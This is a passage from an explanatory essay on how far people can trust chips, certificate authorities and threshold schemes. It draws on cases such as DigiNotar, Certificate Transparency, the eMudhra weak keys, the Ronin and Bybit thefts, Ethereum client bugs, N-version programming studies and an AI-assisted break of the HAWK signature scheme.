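Three attacks published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, defeated these protections. All three require physical access to the computer. The first two worked only with an older type of memory, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended WireTap to newer systems. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, says that the researchers forged a statement describing nonsensical software and that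 it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI processors, which relies on the same protections.

Intel and its rival AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it had no plans to fix TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. SecurityWeek adds that software updates can't repair the weakness behind Battering RAM. Intel pointed to an extra encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically.

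Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves should guard against. He is right about customers who want protection from the cloud company, which always has physical access. Attestation is still useful against an intruder who breaks in over the internet, or an employee who can't get into the machine room. But the hospital now has to trust both the chip maker and whoever guards the building.

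This hurts decentralised services more than large clouds. A large cloud company can at least lock its doors, employ guards and sign a contract. On a network that anyone can join, the operator may be a stranger who keeps the computer at home, and attestation was supposed to make it safe to use that computer without knowing who runs it.

### Pagers and solar inverters

In September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, killing or injuring their owners and people nearby. Someone had hidden explosives in the pagers before delivery, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The explosives were in the body of the device, so even a perfect picture of the chips would not have revealed them. Buyers who want to rule out this sort of attack have to know what every part of a product is for, including the parts that don't compute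 anything.

The evidence about solar inverters is much weaker. An inverter connects solar panels to the electricity grid, and many have a documented remote connection for updates and maintenance. Electricity companies usually install a firewall to block direct communication with the manufacturer. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that were not listed in the product documents. EMSNow's *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reproduces the report, which says undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in some batteries. Such a device could let someone bypass the firewall.

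Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and pv magazine (2025) couldn't verify the story. Schneier notes in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* that Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. An undocumented radio is a security problem whatever its purpose, but it isn't proof of a plan to attack the grid. A manufacturer might have used the same circuit board in several products and left the radio on all of them. The Reuters report shows that officials were worried, but it doesn't give outsiders enough detail to repeat the finding.

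CISA's report on the Contec patient monitor was far more useful because it named the model and described what the device did. A named model and a photograph of the radio would let any competent laboratory buy the same inverter and open it. Governments may have good reasons to keep an investigation secret, but other countries must then decide whether to replace expensive equipment on the word of officials they may not trust.

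### Could Nvidia switch off its chips?

Nvidia makes many of the processors that AI companies use, and in 2025 both the United States and China pressed it over who controls them. In May, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. A press report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* says the bill left open the possibility of further measures, including remote shut-off. That summer, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a back door, according to PC Gamer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says the concern was tracking.

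Nvidia denied that its chips have any such feature and argued that they never should. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's security chief, David Reber, warns that an attacker who took control of a built-in shut-off could disable chips in hospitals and air-traffic systems. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber does not object to software that can locate or disable a device if its owner chooses to use it.

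His case against a secret shut-off is convincing. Buterin's three-signature pause would keep any one party from controlling the switch, but attackers might still find a way to trigger it. Nvidia's statement about its existing chips is harder to assess, because outsiders can't read the chips' full designs. Neither China's summons nor Nvidia's denial shows whether a back door exists. Even if the denial is true, Nvidia can't prove it to a government that distrusts the company. Buterin describes the same problem with secret voting machines.

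Since then the dispute has moved from shutting chips down to locating them. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced software that lets customers track their processors, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) says the software has no shut-off. In March 2026 an industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond. The bill was then one of three chip-security proposals that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

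On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company wants to combat smuggling. The tool lets operators prove the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

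The companies know about the software, so it isn't a secret back door, and being able to locate a chip isn't the same as being able to stop it. But Reber had defended software that customers choose to use, and some customers now have to use it. The requirement proves that Nvidia can attach new conditions to its products after a government tightens the rules, but not that it can switch a chip off remotely.

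### Who can use these checks

An enthusiast can now own a security chip that is largely open to inspection. Huang (2026), in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!*, says the first boards carrying the Baochip-1x left the factory in June. With a modified camera, a buyer can confirm that the chip has the blocks of memory in its published design and no others. Huang developed the method for people who want to manage their own keys without trusting any vendor, a group he admits is a shrinking minority.

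A hospital is unlikely to photograph its own chips, but it could ask suppliers to use an inspectable chip for the small part of a system that holds its keys. Security certificates make this harder. Huang says that the evaluators behind Common Criteria, a widely used standard, consider a flaw less serious if a secret design makes it harder to find. An open chip can therefore get a worse score than a closed one with the same flaw, and banks and governments often won't buy a security chip without a certificate.

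A national laboratory can also buy devices without saying who they are for, destroy some of them and compare their chips with the manufacturer's files. If the files were trustworthy, this would give a government reasonable confidence that a foundry hadn't sabotaged a whole production run of older chips. It would give much less confidence about the newest AI processors, whose parts are far smaller than any that Puschner and colleagues tested.

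Huang also hopes that even occasional inspection will deter sabotage, because hidden circuits are expensive to develop and a single discovery could waste the investment. Inspection should work well as a deterrent for a foundry that wants to keep its customers for decades, but it will work less well for a government that needs to deceive one buyer once and doesn't mind if everyone finds out afterwards.

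## Can an authority be kept and made checkable?

An authority that produces only short pieces of data can publish everything it makes, so watching it costs much less than photographing chips to catch a saboteur. Web certificates are the most developed example. Certificate authorities still decide who gets a certificate, as they did when Szabo complained about them, but public records now let anyone see most of what they have signed.

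### One bad authority is enough

When someone opens their bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate, and the browser checks who signed it. An authority normally keeps its most important key, the root key, in something like a vault. It uses this key to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which it then uses to sign websites' certificates day to day. The browser follows the signatures back until it reaches a root on its built-in list, called a root store.

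The browser has no record of which authority the bank chose, so it accepts a certificate in the bank's name from any authority on the list. Even a bank that chose a very careful authority can therefore be harmed by a careless one. In Buterin's notation this is N of N, because every authority has to behave correctly. Suppose a browser lists 100 authorities, and each has a 99.9% chance of signing no false certificates in a year. The chance that none of the 100 signs one is only about 90%. Each added authority makes every website a little less safe, even though adding authorities looks like decentralisation.

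### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July, and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. The intruder took over all eight signing servers. The investigators identified 531 forged certificates but couldn't rule out others, because each server kept its own activity log and the intruder had tampered with the logs.

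On 19 July, staff repaired a broken routine test, which then revealed some of the forged certificates. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one that covered Google's sites. For weeks, someone used that certificate to pose as Google to about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, and may have read their email and taken their passwords. The number of people is a rough estimate based on 298,140 internet addresses, because several people can share one address.

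The public learned of this on 28 August, when a Gmail user asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Google had built an extra check for its own sites into Chrome, so the browser rejected the certificate even though DigiNotar was on its list. A bank doesn't make its own browser, so a forged certificate for a bank might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Within days the Dutch state took control of DigiNotar's operations, and most browser makers removed the company from their lists. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

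DigiNotar had known for almost six weeks that someone was forging certificates, but the people at risk did not know. Even DigiNotar couldn't produce a full list of the certificates its servers had signed, so nobody could rely on any of them.

### A public record of every certificate

Certificate Transparency, which MDN's *Certificate Transparency* dates to 2013 and links to the DigiNotar break-in and other failures, moves the record out of the authority's hands. The Certificate Transparency project's website describes the steps:

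1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the name.
2. The authority makes a "precertificate", which holds the same information plus a marker that causes browsers to reject it, and sends it to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the owner.
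5. A visitor's browser checks the promises. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
6. Services called monitors read the logs and alert owners to new certificates in their names.

The promise lets the owner use the certificate at once and gives the log's operator time to fix any fault. It also serves as evidence. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a promise can later demand proof that the log contains the certificate, and an operator who can't supply it has not run the log correctly. In *RFC 9162*, the finished version of that standard, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling want browsers and other software eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

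The logs use a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, so that people can check a log without downloading all of it. In a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results for A and B together to get AB, and those for C and D together to get CD. The operator then hashes AB and CD together to get a single top hash, and signs it.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of D and the value AB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the answer with the signed top hash. If someone had altered C, the two wouldn't match. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n certificates needs about log₂ n hashes. These are usually 32 bytes each, so the proofs stay very small.

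| Certificates in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. An operator therefore can't delete a certificate unnoticed.

### A log with two histories

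A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, showing the victim of an attack one that contains a forged certificate and everyone else one that doesn't. Each tree would pass every check made on it alone.

One defence is for people to compare what the log shows them. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* describes an "auditor" inside the browser, which saves the last top hash it saw and asks for proof that the next one extends it. An operator who showed someone a false tree would have to keep that tree going for that person for ever, because the two histories can never merge. Cloudflare, an internet company that runs its own logs, describes auditors who query logs from different parts of the internet and "gossip" about the results. Two different top hashes for the same log at the same size, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator cheated.

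Comparing notes afterwards may be too late to help the victim. A *witness*, an independent organisation that signs a log's top hashes, can help earlier. It remembers the last top hash it signed for the log and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old one. Users' software then rejects any top hash that too few witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures required has to be more than half the number of witnesses (2k > n in a k-of-n scheme), so that any two groups large enough to approve a history share at least one member. With five witnesses and a rule of three signatures, an operator could get two conflicting histories approved only if some witness signed both, which an honest witness never does. If the rule were two signatures, the operator could show one history to two witnesses and the other to two more, and get both approved even if all four were honest.

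Chrome and Safari's basic rule requires less than this. Because both browsers accept signed promises, one authority and two log operators could together fool a visitor with a certificate that never reaches a log. That is still much harder than corrupting one authority. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome will support a new design, Merkle Tree Certificates, which Google expects authorities to offer early in 2027. These certificates contain a proof of inclusion instead of a promise, so an authority can't issue a certificate without logging it.

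### Twelve certificates that nobody read

Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' numerical addresses for millions of devices. Anyone impersonating that service could send people to false websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina put them in public logs, where anyone could have seen them, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first certificate.

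Few organisations were better placed to notice. As well as running logs, Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these:

- Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- It handles so many names that staff couldn't review every new certificate by hand, and its filters weren't good enough to pick out the suspicious ones.
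- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its own names.

Even after the news was public, staff misjudged two reports sent through Cloudflare's channel for security flaws. The right team learned of the problem from a public mailing list on 3 September. Once Cloudflare told Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, Microsoft took about nine hours to start blocking the certificates.

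Fina said it had been testing its own system, had entered the wrong address and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before anyone complained in public, five of them within 33 minutes, so its staff apparently kept revoking them without stopping the practice that produced them.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust it by default. But the discovery was partly luck, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, and a dishonest authority could have kept these ones out of the logs.

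Only Cloudflare knew for certain which certificates it had ordered, and it had the strongest reason to check the public record, so this failure, unlike the xz case, wasn't free riding. A public record protects people only if someone reads it, and reading it is hardest for the organisations with the most names to protect.

Readers also have to look for the right thing. In October 2026, *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) revealed that the private keys of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, included the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Such a key should be a random number 384 bits long. In this kind of cryptography, the public key is calculated by adding a fixed, published point on a curve to itself as many times as the private key specifies. Nobody can work backwards from the public key to a huge, random private key, but anyone can find a private key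 of 4 by trying the first few numbers and seeing which one produces the public key.

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) reports eight weak intermediate keys, any of which would have let a stranger forge a certificate for any website. The certificates that revealed the weakness had been public for about 18 months, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the keys had also passed two independent audits. Monitors usually look for unexpected names, and the names on these certificates were ordinary.

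The logs would still have helped if someone had used the keys. To fool Chrome, a forger would have needed promises from two logs, so a website owner who was watching the logs could have seen the forged certificate.

### Who punishes an authority?

A log can show that an authority has misbehaved, but browser makers are the ones who respond. Google learned of eMudhra's weak keys on Saturday 17 October 2026 and blocked them in Chrome with an update that didn't require users to restart the browser. Apple and Mozilla also blocked the certificates.

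Within a week, eMudhra said it would leave the global web certificate business, which brought in 1% of its revenue, and its chairman complained of "social media amplification". India's technology ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fear-mongering. But the Chrome Root Program announced in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that it would also stop accepting new certificates under the company's last remaining root. The company had not convinced Google that its other keys were safe.

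eMudhra therefore had to prove its keys safe, and Google didn't have to prove them unsafe. This follows from Chrome's policy, which Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* explains in connection with the removal of two other authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in 2025. An authority's value to Chrome's users has to exceed the risk of keeping it.

The logs also make removal less disruptive. Under the last root, Chrome still accepts certificates with a log timestamp no later than 16 November 2026 and rejects newer ones. Existing websites keep working while their owners find another authority. eMudhra can't avoid the rule by backdating certificates, because the timestamps come from the logs.

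Browser makers use this power for more than punishment. DigiCert, a large authority, is reorganising its business because Chrome will allow each authority only two active roots from September 2027. On 3 December 2026, Google gave authorities until 15 March 2027 to stop using ECDSA P-256 keys. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites that still depend on one. Browser makers also choose which logs their browsers accept.

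So anyone who can read a log can detect misconduct, but only a few browser makers can punish it. They had already used that power against DigiNotar before Certificate Transparency gave them better evidence. Their power adds little risk for an ordinary user, because the browser displays every page and could copy every password anyway. Removing an authority can make a bank's website hard to reach, but it can't help a browser maker impersonate the bank.

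The change is harder on authorities, and on countries that want one of their own. eMudhra was one of the few Indian authorities that the major browsers accepted, and Google, an American company, decided whether Chrome would keep trusting its last root. The decision was reasonable, but a worse one might have been just as hard to reverse. Each browser maker keeps its own list, Google published its reasons, and companies can set Chrome to accept a root that Google has dropped. These checks make abuse easier to see and sometimes to avoid, but they don't let an authority appeal to an independent court.

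This central power is also limited to the browser. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that dozens of other products have their own lists of authorities, and that most organisations don't know where all these lists are. The weak eMudhra certificates were not due to expire until 2040, so old devices that don't check for revocation might accept them for years. Nearly two weeks after the first report, Cloudflare was still measuring how much of the internet remained exposed (*4 real?*, 2026).

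### Messages, software and Apple's servers

The same design works wherever a central operator hands out data that should be identical for everyone. In an encrypted messaging app, your phone normally gets your friend's public key from the company's server. A dishonest company could send its own key instead and read the messages. Under *key transparency*, the company commits to a single directory of keys by publishing the top hash of a tree. Your friend's phone checks that the directory holds the right key, and yours checks that it received the same key.

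WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage both have systems of this kind, although iMessage users have to turn the checks on. The design suits messaging because a phone stores its own key and can check the entry automatically. Cloudflare's staff couldn't keep up with checking certificates by hand, but a phone has only a few entries to look for. Each company still writes the app that does the checking, so users remain exposed to a malicious update.

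A log of software releases deals with part of that problem. Google runs one for the programming language Go. When a programmer downloads a public Go package, the tools normally check its hash against the log, so that everyone who asks for the same version gets the same file. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a public log where many other software projects record signatures on their releases, though recording is often optional.

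Such a log would have done little against the SolarWinds or xz attacks, because the attackers put their back doors into files that went to everyone. It is much more useful against a government that secretly orders a vendor to send one hospital a special update. If the hospital's computers install only updates that are in the log, the vendor has to publish the special update's hash there, and people may notice an unexplained extra release.

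Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies the idea to live servers. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone uses attestation to check what software each server is running, and it encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it.

This goes further than a promise not to look at people's data, because Apple would have to log any program it used to spy on them. But Apple also designs the chips that authenticate the servers and the phones that check them, so users still have to trust a single party (1 of 1). Apple would just find it harder to cheat without leaving evidence.

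### How quickly would anyone notice?

If browsers reject unlogged certificates and enough witnesses are honest, a log prevents an authority from forging a certificate for one victim and hiding it from everyone else. But the forged certificate still works until someone notices it and browser makers block it. In DigiNotar's case, 49 days passed between the first forgery and the public warning. With today's logs, Google could have seen the false certificate within about a day, but an attacker who needed only an hour to steal a password would still have succeeded.

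Monitoring is therefore adequate only if owners react before an attacker has had enough time to succeed. A hospital could measure its reaction time with a drill. Without warning the security staff, a manager would order a certificate for the hospital's website from an authority it never uses, then time how long they took to ask about it. The hospital should repeat the drill with a forgotten subdomain and with a numerical address, for which Cloudflare's alerts failed.

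If a hospital's staff take three days to ask about the certificate, a forger could pose as the hospital for at least that long. If a few hundred organisations published how long they took to ask, it would be clearer whether the Fina case was unusual. Researchers would also need to find out how much software outside browsers refuses unlogged certificates, and whether anyone routinely tests the authorities' own keys for weakness.

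## Do several parties fail independently?

Witnesses who sign a log's history and rebuilders who compare program files protect people only if enough of them stay honest and competent at the same time. The same is true of any threshold scheme, which adds less protection if a single cause can make several of the parties fail together.

Suppose a hospital installs an update only if three of five signers approve it, and each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised, or coming under an attacker's control, in a given year. Suppose also that the signers are independent, so one being compromised doesn't make another more likely to be. There are ten ways to pick three signers out of five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances that four or five are compromised brings the total to about 0.12%. The risk with a single signer would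 be 5%, more than forty times as high.

The risk rises if there is also a 1% chance of a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parties fail together, such as a flaw in the signing software that all five use. The total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, and the shared flaw accounts for nine-tenths of it. The scheme is still safer than a single signer, but the risk is almost ten times the figure from the first calculation.

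The hospital might respond by requiring more signatures. The table shows the effect if each signer is also unavailable 5% of the time.

| Signatures required | Attacker succeeds, no shared flaw | Attacker succeeds, 1% chance of a shared flaw | Genuine update blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
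| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 22.6% |

If the signers are independent, requiring all five signatures makes a forgery very unlikely, but it also blocks a genuine update about 23% of the time. If they share a flaw, the hospital still has genuine updates blocked but gains little protection, because moving from three signatures to five lowers the risk of forgery only from 1.1% to 1.0%. It would do better to find and remove the flaw. Absences can also have a shared cause, such as a cloud outage that takes all five signers offline.

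### When some of the parties lie

Parties who keep a shared record have a harder problem than signers, because a dishonest party can tell different people different things. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine failure*. *Deconstructing the Decentralization Trilemma* (Halpin, 2020) takes the idea from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues and applies it to any party that may behave in any way, including lying or going offline. In the standard setting, where messages can take any length of time to arrive, n parties can tolerate f such failures only if n is at least 3f + 1.

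The reason is that f parties may never answer, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from only n − f. Any two groups of that size have at least n − 2f members in common. Up to f of those may be liars who support one decision in the first group and the opposite decision in the second. At least one common member must be honest to prevent the groups from reaching opposite decisions, so n − 2f must be greater than f.

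Three hospitals can't reliably agree if one of them lies. Suppose A and B are honest, C is not, and messages between A and B are slow. A and B can each wait for only one reply, in case the other hospital has gone silent. C tells A to install an update and tells B to reject it. If A already favoured installing and B favoured rejecting, each counts two matching votes, so A installs the update and B rejects it.

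With four hospitals, one of which may lie, a decision takes three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two hospitals, so at least one hospital in both groups is honest. With seven hospitals, two of which may lie, a decision takes five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three hospitals, so again at least one is honest. Five or six hospitals can still tolerate only one liar. The rule of three log witnesses out of five does not meet this standard, because two groups of three may share only one witness, and that witness may be dishonest.

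The formula doesn't predict how many parties will fail. Seven parties can still reach the right answer if two of them lie, but not if a bug makes five of them give the same wrong answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared bugs by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. This method, called *N-version programming*, works best if different people make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether they do.

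Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They did not allow the students to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

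Even the worst program was right 99% of the time, but two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number for independent programs at 127. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

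Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, the longest program had about a thousand lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

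Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same task to AI systems that write software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
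| Cases where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Using a different model or language didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

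Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three that went with the majority failed 131 times. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the first average, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. That benefit is still useful because a buyer can't always tell in advance which program is the bad one.

### Nine keys and one company

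Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum over a bridge, which paid out when five of nine computers, called validators, signed a withdrawal. In March 2022 thieves forged two withdrawals and took about $600 million, according to Carpenter (2022) in *Axie Infinity's $600 million hacking undercuts trust in crypto*.

They started with one employee of Sky Mavis, the company behind the game. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so breaking into its systems gave the thieves four of the five signatures they needed. The fifth came from a separate organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission.

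Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so there were at most six independent parties. A thief needed to defeat five validators, and one who defeated Sky Mavis needed only one more. Because of the forgotten permission, defeating Sky Mavis alone was enough.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind, which is the trade-off between forgery and delay in the table above. Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight after the theft. A threshold of eight would have made this attack much harder, because the thieves would have needed three more validators. Ronin also blamed the small number of validators and said it eventually wanted more than 100, but extra validators help only if other organisations run them.

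Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal had failed. Sky Mavis then promised to repay everyone, partly from a new $150 million investment. The company was the weak point in the scheme, but it also gave users the kind of recourse that Schneier says blockchains lack.

### Three signers and one screen

In February 2025, thieves robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal any of its signers' keys. Bybit kept much of its money in a digital wallet that required three of six signers to approve each transaction, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost $1.46 billion.

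All three were using a web page run by another company, Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe how the attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The altered page worked normally except when one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction. It then substituted a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. After the signer approved it, the page restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw nothing odd.

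The signers could have caught the change on their own signing devices, which received the real transaction. But such devices would have shown much of it as long strings of characters, and the false transaction looked much like a genuine one. Requiring all six signatures would probably not have helped either, because the other three signers would have been looking at the same page.

In an essay hosted by the Nakamoto Institute, Szabo argues that thresholds force cheats to conspire, which protects against dishonest signers. But Bybit's signers were apparently honest, and the attackers only had to deceive them. Bybit (2025) stressed that investigators had found no break-in on its own systems. That is some defence of its staff, but its customers were still exposed because the attackers needed to compromise only one developer at a supplier.

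Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have had a separate internal service check each transaction against fixed rules. Such a service would have helped because it wouldn't have depended on Safe's web page. For the same reason, a hospital with three signers should have at least one of them examine updates with different tools from the others.

### Ethereum's different programs

Ethereum provides better news about diversity. The people who maintain its record can choose between several programs, called clients, which separate teams have written. Their computers vote on each addition to the record, and an addition becomes final, or practically irreversible, once two-thirds of the votes support it. (Ethereum weights the votes by how much money each voter has put at stake.)

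On 4 December 2025, a bug in the Ethereum client Prysm made nearly all the computers running it repeat so much old work that they couldn't respond in time. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports that participation in the network's votes fell to 75% and that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, the batches in which it adds transactions. The other clients didn't have the bug and kept running. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) reports that Ethereum never stopped making additions final. Participation recovered to above 95% within about four and a half hours.

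The outcome depended on Prysm's share. If a client with more than a third of the votes fails, the rest can't reach two-thirds, and nothing becomes final until it recovers. If a client has more than two-thirds, some bugs could make a false record final. Prysm once had over 70%, and at that share the December bug would have stopped Ethereum from making anything final. The campaign to persuade people to switch therefore seems to have helped.

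But by then too many operators used another client, Lighthouse. Prysm's report cites an estimate that Lighthouse's share was more than 56%. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) found that about 45% of the blocks it could classify came from operators who used only Lighthouse. Both figures are well above a third, so a serious bug in Lighthouse could have stopped the chain from finalising blocks, which the Prysm bug did not do.

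Separately written clients have also failed together. In May 2023 a flood of votes for old blocks overwhelmed both Prysm and another client, Teku. Participation fell as low as 31%, and Ethereum twice stopped finalising new blocks before it recovered unaided. Lighthouse kept working because it ignored the old votes. Prysm's developers had chosen to process them because they would matter if the network ever split into rival versions, and they say Lighthouse's choice could have caused trouble in such a split. The clients protected Ethereum here because their developers had disagreed about what to prepare for, and that kind of diversity is more useful than just having different authors.

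Clients that follow the same instructions can share the same mistakes. In February 2025, three clients accepted an invalid block on Holesky, a network that developers use for testing. Seri-Levi, in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, explains that all three had the wrong address for deposits, and that together they ran most of the network. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that one of the teams traced the error to a specification that covered only the main network. Nine days later, on another test network, every client had trouble with the same unexpected message. van der Wijden (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, says they were all following the same rule. Nobody lost real money because these were test networks, but adding more clients that followed the same rule would not have corrected it.

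### The same mathematics

Signers who share no staff, supplier or screen often still use the same mathematics. If all five use one signature scheme, anyone who finds a quick way to work out its private keys from its public ones can forge all five signatures without breaking into anything. A threshold normally makes an attacker's work harder, but it adds no protection against this attack. A central defender who uses the scheme is also vulnerable.

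In July 2026 this nearly happened. HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures that could resist attack by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a way to halve the effective strength of HAWK's keys. The research took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

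Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, its larger keys remain impractical to break, and the attack doesn't work on the other candidates. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the evaluation process worked as intended. That is fair, but the experts had missed the flaw for two years, so their approval of other schemes is weaker evidence than it used to be. They had come close to disaster before with SIKE, a candidate that could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic warned that many ciphers already in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve, and said it had begun to audit other schemes.

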